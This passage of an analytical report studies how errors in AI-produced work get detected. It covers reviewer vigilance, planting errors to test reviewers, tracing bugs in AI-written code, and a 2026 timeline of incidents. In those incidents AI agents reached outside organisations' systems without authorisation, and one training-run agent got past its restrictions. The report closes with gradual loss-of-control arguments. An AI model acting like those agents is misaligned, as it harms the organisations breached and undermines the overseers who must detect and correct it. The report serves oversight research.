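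Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition where the target appeared in 1 to 30 percent of images and one where it appeared in 40 to 60 percent. When targets were rarer, people were much less willing to report one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find. The true effect may be smaller, because the most extreme results came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. Attention also seems to play a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) traced most misses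 of rare targets to lapses of attention.

Real targets can be much rarer than in most of these experiments. Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

If the effect carries over to reading reports and code, which these experiments did not test, better AI systems would make their remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI-drafted reports contain an error and reviewers miss 10 percent of those errors, so 10 escape. A better system produces only 20 faulty reports, but the reviewers, now used to finding nothing, miss 35 percent, so 7 escape. Errors fall by 80 percent, but escapes fall by only 30 percent.

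Planting errors could help keep reviewers alert, but the benefit is narrow. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of 250 displays. In one version, they mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms.

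In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that this happened because the students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, without searching more items.

Repeatedly planting wrong figures at the consultancy could therefore train reviewers to check figures but not to notice omissions. The miss rate on planted errors would fall while the miss rate on other errors stayed the same, and Mills's estimate would become less accurate the longer the programme ran. Regularly changing the types of planted error would help, as would planting some types only occasionally to test whether reviewers have also improved at catching errors they don't expect.

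### Wrong AI output in front of experts

Researchers have also planted errors in AI advice to see whether experts resist the wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. This comparison doesn't include mammograms rated without a suggestion, so some of the gap reflects help from the correct suggestions.

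A wrong suggestion can therefore also change the mind of someone who would otherwise have been right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this by asking pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before and after seeing AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment about whether the sample was above a 25 percent threshold. In another 29, correct advice fixed a mistake. The 560 assessments include those where the advice was right, so the 7 percent is not a miss rate. The share must have been higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

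Reviewers can miss far more errors when the output looks convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with advice from a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer 92 percent of the time if no cited source seemed to support the advice, and only 35 percent of the time if one did. The questions with a supporting source may have differed in other ways, so the citation may not explain the whole drop.

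An editor who plants a wrong figure in an AI-drafted report should therefore give it the same kind of plausible source and confident wording that the system's own errors have. A number with no source would probably be easier to catch. The firm could also have some reviewers form their own view before they see the draft, as the pathologists did, to distinguish errors reviewers cannot recognise from errors they miss because the draft has swayed them.

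### Costs and risks

Reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. Pădurean and colleagues warned their students that the AI model was likely to make mistakes, which makes sense in teaching but would distort a measurement of normal vigilance. A firm cannot hide the programme for long, since reviewers will talk to each other, and secrecy would damage their trust in the firm. It can keep the timing unpredictable and spread the planted errors thinly over the year. Using the scores to rank or discipline people, as airports do, gives them a strong reason to look for planted errors and neglect real ones.

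Planting errors also takes time. If an editor needs 15 minutes to write, record and remove each one, and reviewers need 5 minutes to report it, 50 errors take almost 17 hours. Reviewers may resent spending time on problems their own firm created.

The most serious risk is that a planted error reaches a customer. QATestLab's *What Is Software Bug Seeding?* describes forgetting to remove planted bugs as the main problem with the method, and adds that removing them can create new bugs. The company recommends planting bugs only in separate branches of the code and checking twice that they are gone. The airport method is safer because the fictional weapon exists only in the image of the bag.

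The consultancy can do much the same by planting errors only in a review copy and sending out the clean original. Somebody then has to transfer the reviewers' real corrections to the original, and a correction lost in the transfer would be an escape. If an AI agent acts on its own output within seconds, a person may not have time to remove a planted error, so the test should run in a copy of the system with no access to real customers or data.

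## Tracing errors to AI or human work

Unless an error was planted as a test, an organisation has to work out afterwards whether an AI system or a person made it. If it doesn't, the overall detection rate can hide a decline in how well people check AI work. Suppose 500 errors enter a firm's work each year, 400 in work by people and 100 in work by AI systems, and reviewers find 80 percent of both. The next year they still find 80 percent of the errors in human work but only 60 percent of those in AI work. The overall rate falls from 80 to 76 percent, which a manager could easily put down to chance, even though the number of AI errors that escape has doubled from 20 to 40.

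### Three questions about one error

The term "AI error" can mean several things, so an organisation should ask who produced the faulty part, who specified it, and which check should have caught it. In the consultancy's market report, the AI system produced the wrong growth figure, the instructions were sound, and the reviewer could have caught the mistake by checking the source table.

Now suppose a manager had told the system to use the wrong country's table, and the system copied the figure correctly. The system still wrote the faulty sentence, but the error came from the manager's instructions. Comparing the report with the source table would not have revealed it, so someone would have had to compare the instructions with the customer's request. A firm that logged both cases as AI errors might replace the system, which would not prevent the second.

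Most research on the origin of errors concerns code, because software projects keep a record of every change. It mainly identifies who produced the faulty part.

### One bug, four methods

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in librealsense, Intel's software for its RealSense cameras. The AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant, DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC, but never defined it, so the script failed when it reached that line. About three weeks later, a maintainer added a line that set the constant to 3.

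The simplest way to trace such a bug is to read the commit metadata. Git, the system most projects use to record changes, stores an author name, an email address and a message with every commit. Liu and colleagues searched these for signs of AI use, such as an agent's account name or a "Co-authored-by" line naming an AI tool, and attributed the faulty commit to Copilot. They would have found no such signs if a developer had pasted the same code into their own commit.

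Searches for AI commits can miss nearly all of them. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) examined more than 180 million code repositories and found that AI tools leave four kinds of trace: a dedicated account, a signature in the commit message, a tag after the developer's name, or only a configuration file in the project. In data up to late 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Anthropic's Claude Code. A search for its account alone would have found 28,154, or 3.3 percent. They also found only 843 commits by OpenAI's Codex, although it had opened 814,522 pull requests in a separate dataset, AIDev. They explain that projects often squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which erases the agent's name.

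The traces also vary in reliability. In hand-checked samples, every match on an account name was correct, but matches on message signatures were correct 75 percent of the time in one dataset and 91 percent in a later one.

Line history is more specific, since Git can show which commit last changed each line in a file. Before the fix, Git would correctly trace the line with the undefined constant to Copilot's commit. If somebody had since changed the line's indentation, Git would trace it to that person instead. Git traces the new line that defines the constant to the maintainer, who added it only because Copilot had left it out.

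The SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005, starts from the fix and works backwards:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, often by looking for words such as "fix" in its message.
2. List the old lines that the fix deleted or replaced.
3. Use line history to find the commit that last changed each of those lines.
4. Treat those commits as the likely causes.

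Liu and colleagues show part of the librealsense fix, and that part only adds a line. With no old line to trace, SZZ would miss Copilot's commit. The maintainer also mentions that the fix addresses a second bug. If the maintainer deleted lines to repair it, SZZ would trace them to a commit that may have had nothing to do with the constant.

SZZ should do better on a bug in firecrawl, a tool for extracting data from websites. Devin, an AI agent made by Cognition, passed an undefined variable to a function, and the maintainer removed it 42 days later. SZZ can trace the removed text to Devin's commit, provided nobody edited the line in between.

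Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, tested SZZ on 200 Linux kernel fixes for which developers had recorded the cause. On average, 49 percent of the commits SZZ named were correct (precision), and it found 60 percent of the true causes (recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.54, and two decades of refinements by other researchers had raised that only to 0.64. Risse and Böhme's AI agent, which searched for the cause using the fix and the history of the affected files, scored 0.81. An earlier version of the agent scored between 0.60 and 0.75 on three other collections of bugs, so the kernel result may be better than most projects could expect.

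Static analysers, which look for known warning signs in code without running it, can flag possible errors before anyone fixes them. Liu and colleagues ran them on the files in each AI commit, before and after the change. If a warning appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed, they counted it as an issue the commit had introduced. This method works well for the librealsense bug because analysers look for undefined names. Checking the code with an analyser before the merge should therefore have caught the mistake.

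But if Copilot had set the constant to 30 instead of 3, an analyser would probably have found nothing wrong. Analysers also flag harmless code. Two of the researchers inspected 99 of the reported issues and found that about 86 percent were real.

None of these methods shows who specified the error. A commit rarely includes the instructions that the developer gave the AI tool.

### How often the labels are wrong

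Liu and colleagues also checked their attribution rules by hand, and all 99 commits they could verify were correctly labelled. But they checked against the same metadata that the rules use, so the result shows that the rules read that metadata correctly, not that the AI tool wrote the code.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) did a stricter audit in *Will It Survive?*, inspecting the individual commits in each of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to AI agents.

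| Who made the substantive code changes | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | 218 | 67.1% |
| Both the agent and a person | 71 | 21.8% |
| Only a person | 20 | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 16 | 4.9% |

A second rater independently classified 100 of them and agreed closely with the first (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). The labels were more accurate for Devin than for assistants that developers supervise more closely, such as Copilot and Codex. Among the audited pull requests in Rahman and colleagues' main analysis, the agent had made substantive changes in 98 percent of Devin's but only 83 percent of those by the more closely supervised assistants.

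The audit did not cover pull requests labelled as human work, which may contain undisclosed AI code. Mislabelling on both sides makes AI and human work look more alike. Suppose that 4 percent of AI changes and 2 percent of human changes later need a fix. If 6 percent of the changes labelled AI are really human and 30 percent of those labelled human are really AI, the measured rates are 3.9 and 2.6 percent. AI changes would then appear to need fixing 1.5 times as often as human changes, instead of twice as often. The 30 percent is a guess, and the real share will be harder to estimate as more developers use AI tools.

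### Warnings that remain and lines that change

The largest studies of AI-written code track analyser warnings or edited lines, because software can count these automatically. A warning or an edit does not show that someone has found an error, so these studies do not measure detection latency. A warning can remain for years in code that works, and developers often edit correct code to add a feature.

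Liu and colleagues analysed 302,579 AI commits from 6,299 repositories. About 9 percent of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3 percent were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version of the project.

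That figure is probably too low. In a hand-checked sample, the accuracy scores imply that 9 of the 54 issues counted as gone were still present, while 6 of the 45 counted as surviving were gone. If the same error rates held for all the tracked issues, about a third would have survived. But the sample is small and has a much higher share of surviving issues than the full data.

Older issues were no less likely to remain than newer ones: 23 percent of those more than nine months old remained, compared with 21 percent of those less than three months old. Perhaps developers remove most issues within weeks and rarely return to the rest, but the mix of projects and tools also changed over time. Liu and colleagues could not be sure which commits were free of AI help, so they had no human-written code for comparison and could not show whether 22.7 percent is unusual.

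Comparisons between tools need similar care because the size of the changes may explain much of the difference. Claude commits introduced 1.95 issues on average, compared with 0.89 for Devin commits. But *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a similar analysis of 1,210 bug fixes written by agents, found that differences between agents largely disappeared after accounting for the size of the changes.

Rahman and colleagues compared code written by AI agents and by humans within the same projects. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025. By then, developers or their tools had changed or deleted 28.0 percent of the agent-written lines and 34.5 percent of the human-written ones. The agent-written lines changed at a 17 percent lower rate (hazard ratio 0.83, 95 percent confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93).

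These figures give every pull request the same weight. When every line counts equally, the hazard ratio is 0.91 and the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference could be due to chance. A few huge pull requests dominate this second calculation, including one that contributed 42 percent of all Devin's lines. Neither calculation supports the common worry that developers soon have to replace AI code.

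How long code stays unchanged is limited evidence of how many errors it contains, since a line can stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has found what is wrong with it. Rahman and colleagues tried to separate these cases by looking at why developers changed the code. Bug fixes made up 35.6 percent of the commits that modified agent code and 32.5 percent of those that modified human code, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They saw no sign in this that defects in agent code surface later. But the test cannot detect errors that nobody had fixed by the end of 2025, and it relied on keywords that the researchers had not checked against human judgment.

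Keyword matching can badly distort the results of this kind of study. When Rahman and colleagues let keywords match parts of words, "auth", a keyword for security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" lines that agents add to commits. The measured share of testing and security work on agent code rose from 3.9 to 29.7 percent.

### Do AI changes cause more bugs?

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, come closest to counting discovered errors. For each merged pull request, they looked for a later one that was labelled as a fix, merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files. They found one for 22.9 percent of the agents' pull requests. They then used an AI model, which they had tested against human judgments, to compare each pair of changes. By this measure, only 4.5 percent of the agents' pull requests introduced a problem that the later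 one fixed, so relying on labels and shared files would have overstated the problem fivefold.

In the period with data for both groups, 3.68 percent of agent pull requests and 2.34 percent of human ones needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents may have made more errors, or people may have found the agents' errors sooner. An error that takes three months to find is not in the data, and the dates show when a fix was merged, which may be some time after the error was found.

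Two studies point the other way. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used SZZ to compare 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, dividing each project's period of agent use into four quarters. In every quarter, the agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than the people's to contain a commit that SZZ identified as the cause of a bug, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last.

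The version of SZZ they used had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 in an earlier test, so most of the commits it flags may not have caused a bug. If 8 percent of agent changes and 5 percent of human changes really cause a bug, and false alarms are equally common in both groups, a tool with this accuracy would flag about 12 percent of agent changes and 10 percent of human changes. The measured ratio would then be 1.2 instead of the true 1.6, and a difference that small could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

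Random mistakes like these would shrink a difference without reversing it. But SZZ also misses bugs that developers fix only by adding code, as in librealsense. If agents are more prone to omissions than people are, SZZ would make agents look better than they are, though nobody has shown that this happened. The one significant result is also weakly supported because it depends on the last quarter, which had the least time for bugs to come to light.

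Khosravani and Mockus used a rougher version of SZZ. For each bug fix by a person, they checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had made it 0.33 times as often as expected from its share of the project's commits. The ratios for two other agents, OpenHands and Aider, were 0.38 and 0.56. They consider this their weakest evidence on code quality, because 15 to 46 percent of recent commits, often including the true previous commit, were missing from the data.

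Counting only fixes by people creates another bias. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, people wrote 27 percent of the fixes to agent work but 89 percent of the fixes to human work. If that pattern held in Khosravani and Mockus's data, the ratio would be about 0.3 in a project with little AI code, even if AI and human changes needed fixing equally often. Their low ratios could therefore arise just because agents repair much of their own work.

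Takerngsaksiri and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they checked whether each fix repaired the earlier change. Their evidence suggests that agents' changes needed early fixes somewhat more often than human changes. But the pull requests they studied date from December 2024 to July 2025, and newer agents may do better or worse.

Linux developers use "Fixes" tags to record which change caused a bug. If they also recorded the date of the first report and whether an AI tool wrote the faulty change, anyone could directly compare the detection latency of AI and human errors.

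### Records for written and analytical work

Reports and spreadsheets seldom have a history as detailed as that of code. A word processor's change log may help, but it shows text pasted from an AI system under the name of the person who pasted it. Khosravani and Mockus call for a standard line in every commit that states whether AI helped to write it. An organisation could do something similar for documents by keeping:

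- the instructions and source files it gave the AI system;
- the system's output, saved before anyone edits it;
- every later version, with the name of the person or system that changed it;
- the source or calculation behind each important figure;
- what each reviewer checked, and what they compared it with.

When the analyst reports in August that the market grew by 4 percent, the consultancy can look for the first place where the wrong figure, 14 percent, appears. If it first appears in the AI system's unedited output and the figure in the source table is 4, the system produced the error. If it first appears in a later version, whoever made that edit introduced it. If it was already in the instructions, the error came from the person who wrote them. The consultancy can then check the review record to see whether anyone compared the figure with the table.

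Omissions are harder to trace because the missing text may not appear in any version. SZZ fails for the same reason when a fix only adds lines. Someone has to compare the instructions with the output. If the manager asked for a section on risks and the system left it out, the system made the error. If nobody asked for one, the specification was at fault. If an editor deleted the section later, the saved versions would show it.

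Staff will sometimes forget to save the AI output, so the firm should have two people independently classify a sample of errors and see how often they agree. It should also keep "mixed" and "unclear" as separate categories, as Rahman and colleagues did. Suppose 40 of a year's 75 escapes came from AI systems, 20 from people and 15 from both. The AI share is 53 percent if the firm counts the mixed cases as human and 73 percent if it counts them as AI. If the firm changed this rule between years, the AI share could appear to rise by 20 percentage points with no change in the work.

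## Who found errors in AI work in 2025 and 2026, and how late

In 2025, academics reportedly found that a report by the consulting firm Deloitte cited works that do not exist and misstated a Federal Court judgment, according to *Government of Australia*, a page in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI incidents. Deloitte had written the report, on welfare compliance, for an Australian government department for $439,000. The firm later acknowledged limited use of generative AI, issued a corrected version and refunded part of the fee.

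The false references were an escape, and outsiders found them. The register dates the incident to 22 August 2025 but does not record how long before then the references entered the report. The people it lists as harmed include scholars whom the report cited wrongly. A scholar would recognise a made-up book under her own name at once, but a civil servant would have to look it up. How long an invented reference goes undetected may therefore depend on whether the scholar it names happens to read the report.

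Lawyers have also cited non-existent judgments in court filings, and invented references have appeared in conference papers. The errors are probably found sooner in court, because the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up every judgment. Reviewers of a conference paper seldom have time to check thirty references, so the false ones may go unnoticed for months, until somebody runs a whole conference's references through a program and finds many on the same day.

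Lists of such cases cannot be used to calculate an escape rate, because they include only the errors that escaped. If a lawyer deletes an invented judgment before filing, it never appears in a court record. Judges or opposing lawyers will therefore have found most of the listed errors, however well lawyers check their own drafts.

### AI agents that acted without permission

An AI agent can also make an error by acting without permission, such as by entering another organisation's computer system. The company that runs the agent is responsible for this. The error enters at the first unauthorised action and escapes once it affects a system outside the company. The table lists the Deloitte report and the main agent cases public by mid-November 2026.

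| Case | Entry | First notice by anyone | Recognition by the responsible organisation | Disclosure | First finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report | Unknown | By 22 August 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Academics |
| Anthropic, three cases | April 2026 for the earliest | 23 July | 24 July | 27 July to partner and victims; 30 July to the public | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, its own research systems | 12 May 2026 | Late May | 19 July | 21 July in part; 26 August in detail | A team at OpenAI |
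| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | About 13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, German wiki | May 2026 | June | Unknown | Late August by researchers; by 7 September by OpenAI | The wiki's moderators |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 2026 | August | August | September, to the Australian government | Probably OpenAI |
| OpenAI, training run | 20 September 2026 | Minutes later | About two hours later | By 25 September | OpenAI |
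| Google | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | By October | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 2026 | Unknown |
| AI companies, Indian organisations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 15 October 2026 | The AI companies |

### Three cases found in two days

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Anthropic began to search the records of its own security tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, belonging to three incidents, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Staff saw the first suspicious records on the day the search began and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

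The earliest incident happened in April, so its latency was between 85 and 114 days. The search took only two days, which suggests that the delay came mostly from nobody looking and that the errors were not especially hard to recognise. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the test logs as they came in, or reviewing them more thoroughly, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, a public software registry's security system took about an hour to remove something the agent had posted, but neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew until July that an agent in the test had reached the internet.

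### What counts as noticing

OpenAI had earlier chances to discover what its agents were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised messages between agents on the company's research systems to 12 May, and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team saw instances of both in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what this activity meant, and testing resumed.

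The latency on OpenAI's own systems therefore depends on what the team understood in late May. If they knew the activity was forbidden, the latency was 14 to 19 days, and most of the 68-day delay came from the news not reaching the right people inside the company. If they saw strange activity but did not recognise it as a breach, the latency was 68 days.

On 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company's own monitoring had caught the intrusion earlier that week. Its staff did not know who was responsible. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, a day after an internal security alert.

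Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company on 16 November, states that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. No court has tested the complaint's allegations. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story based partly on unnamed sources, states that the two companies first communicated on or around 20 July. OpenAI said that Reuters' reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

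The disagreement changes the latency by a day or two at most, but it matters for judging OpenAI's checks, because either an internal alarm worked late or no internal check worked at all. Even by OpenAI's account, an outsider probably helped, since Hugging Face had published its disclosure four days before OpenAI made the connection.

Detection was faster in a later case, on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past its restrictions. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If discovery requires a person to recognise the error, the latency could be as long as two hours. OpenAI had strengthened its security since July, so the improvement may be real, but one case isn't enough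 to establish it.

### Known but not disclosed

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a report by independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective. They found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German programming wiki over about two months. The activity began in May and the wiki's moderators started deleting pages in June, but the researchers did not publish their report until late August. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had covered it.

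OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity. About half of the accounts had names referring to the company, and the edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to it. The researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, and if the activity lasted about two months from May, OpenAI knew by roughly July and took one to two months to confirm it publicly. Unnamed employees also told Reuters that they had known for weeks. If the researchers' report is taken as the discovery date, the latency is about three to four months. The moderators had noticed unwanted pages much earlier, but they may not have known whose agents were responsible.

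Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints OpenAI's statement that it had treated misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended, largely as a research question, and that standards for disclosing such incidents were overdue. Nolan notes that the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the models it considers riskiest to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

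The Australian government also learned of an incident from the company responsible. In June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found. OpenAI learned of the access in August, one to three months after it happened, and told the government in September.

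Many other discoveries remain private. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit but had told investigators of more than 80. The article points out that these were self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed attacks. On these figures, OpenAI had not made at least 53 known cases public, about two thirds of the total. The gap is evidence about disclosure and does not show that OpenAI was slow to find the cases. A company spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

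### Several discoveries from one alarm

Hugging Face's discovery led to OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI began a wider review of its own. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. One error can affect several organisations, so this is not a count of errors. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) adds that the company was analysing about 50 petabytes of data and expected the work to take months. These reviews could raise the average detection latency by turning up old errors, as may have happened after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

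India's cases became public in October. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports on an advisory from CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency. Several AI companies had told the agency that their agents had entered Indian organisations' live systems during research and testing. None of those organisations had detected the access. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion piece, adds that the companies found the cases in internal reviews and that the advisory names neither the companies nor the organisations. OpenAI or another company could therefore have already disclosed some of these cases elsewhere.

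Several cases also involve the same outside testing company, Irregular. Anthropic's three incidents occurred in tests involving Irregular, and Meta blamed its own case on a mistake by the firm. OpenAI has described another incident that Irregular investigated, and says Irregular knew of related incidents at other labs in the same testing environment. As with the SPAC warrants, one mistake can produce errors at several companies that appear unconnected.

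Meta confirmed its case in August after the news site The Information reported it. Journalists were therefore the first to disclose the error publicly, but they may have learned of it from someone who already knew. Google has also acknowledged a case and, like Meta, blamed a misconfigured test environment. We don't have a discovery date for either case, so we can't calculate how long detection took.

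### Latency and outsider share

Six of the cases have dates precise enough for at least a rough calculation.

| Case | Entry to first notice | Entry to recognition by the responsible organisation | Recognition to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest case | 84–113 days | 85–114 days | 6 days |
| OpenAI, its own research systems | 14–19 days | 68 days | 2 days in part, 38 in detail |
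| OpenAI, Hugging Face | About 2 days | 9 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Up to 60 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 32–91 days | 32–91 days | 1–60 days, to the government |
| OpenAI, training run | Minutes | About 2 hours | Up to 5 days |

An average of these numbers would mean little. Anthropic's delay depended on when OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. If that announcement had come a month later, the error would probably have lasted a month longer, even with the same routine checks at Anthropic.

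The share of errors that outsiders found depends on how one counts. If Anthropic's incidents count as three errors and the Indian ones as one, outsiders found three of the ten errors with a known or probable first finder (in Deloitte's report, at Hugging Face and on the wiki), or 30 percent. Counting Anthropic's incidents as one error raises the share to three in eight, or 38 percent. If Anthropic's incidents count as three but the intrusion at Hugging Face was part of the activity that OpenAI's team saw in May, the share drops to two in nine, or 22 percent.

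Outsiders probably found a larger share of the public incidents than of all incidents, because a company can more easily keep quiet about an error it found itself than one somebody else found. For example, if outsiders had found 5 of OpenAI's 27 public incidents and none of the other 53, their share would be 19 percent of the public incidents but only 6 percent of all 80.

A list based on companies' own publications has the opposite bias, since it probably includes few errors that outsiders found first. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents taken from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and 3 came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for more of the incidents only because it publishes more examples, so these counts don't show that its agents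 misbehave more often than OpenAI's.

The cases prove that errors by AI systems can last for months and that outsiders sometimes find them first. They are too few and too selectively published to show how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common. Most of the agent cases come from tests and training, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, so they are weak evidence of how long a mistake would last in an ordinary report or spreadsheet.

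Anthropic's review is the only one here with a published count of the work searched. It identified six runs out of 141,006, about one in 23,500, but the staff were looking for one kind of error in one kind of test. If a company repeated the same search every quarter and published the number of runs each time, outsiders could at least see whether that kind of error was becoming more common and being found sooner.

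## Why slow loss of control would lengthen detection latency

The agent cases of 2026 show that errors in AI work can last for months, but not whether detection is getting slower. The reason to expect slower detection comes from arguments that people could lose control of AI systems gradually, without any single dramatic failure.

### Two accounts of gradual failure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure over a short time from those that are not. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. Machine learning can try huge numbers of strategies and keep whatever scores well, so it helps far more with the measurable goals.

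People therefore give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profit in place of value to customers. For a while, they notice when a stand-in goes wrong and replace it with a better one. As the systems become more complex, this gets too hard for people, and they hand it to machines as well. In one of Christiano's examples, law enforcement that aims for fewer complaints ends up hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints. He thinks people may never agree that things have gone wrong.

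*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its users asked. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems replaced much of that contribution, there would be less pressure to serve people. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that did not, and AI systems would probably work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee them. The economy could still look healthy by the usual measures.

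Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that limits it. He expects public conflict and organised resistance to change the course of events. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that companies would use their growing economic power to influence governments and public opinion. The disagreement matters for detection latency because people who distrust AI systems have a reason to look for their errors.

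The link between gradual loss of control and longer detection latency is an inference. Neither Christiano's essay nor Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* treats the time to discovery as a measure of lost control. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation. Chan and colleagues would record the time to discovery, but as a check on oversight inside AI companies.

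### From weaker inspection to later discovery

The inference has four steps:

1. People inspect AI work less closely, or understand less of what they inspect.
2. More errors then come to light only through their consequences.
3. Consequences usually appear later than an inspection would have taken place, and often to somebody else, such as a customer.
4. Latency and the escape rate therefore rise together.

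The best recent evidence for the first step comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who compared code review in open-source AI projects in early 2024 with review between late 2025 and mid-2026. In both periods, human reviewers looked at about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI use. But by June 2026, the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46 percent for the others. The typical regular contributor was submitting 183 percent more code, so reviewers may have been writing as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

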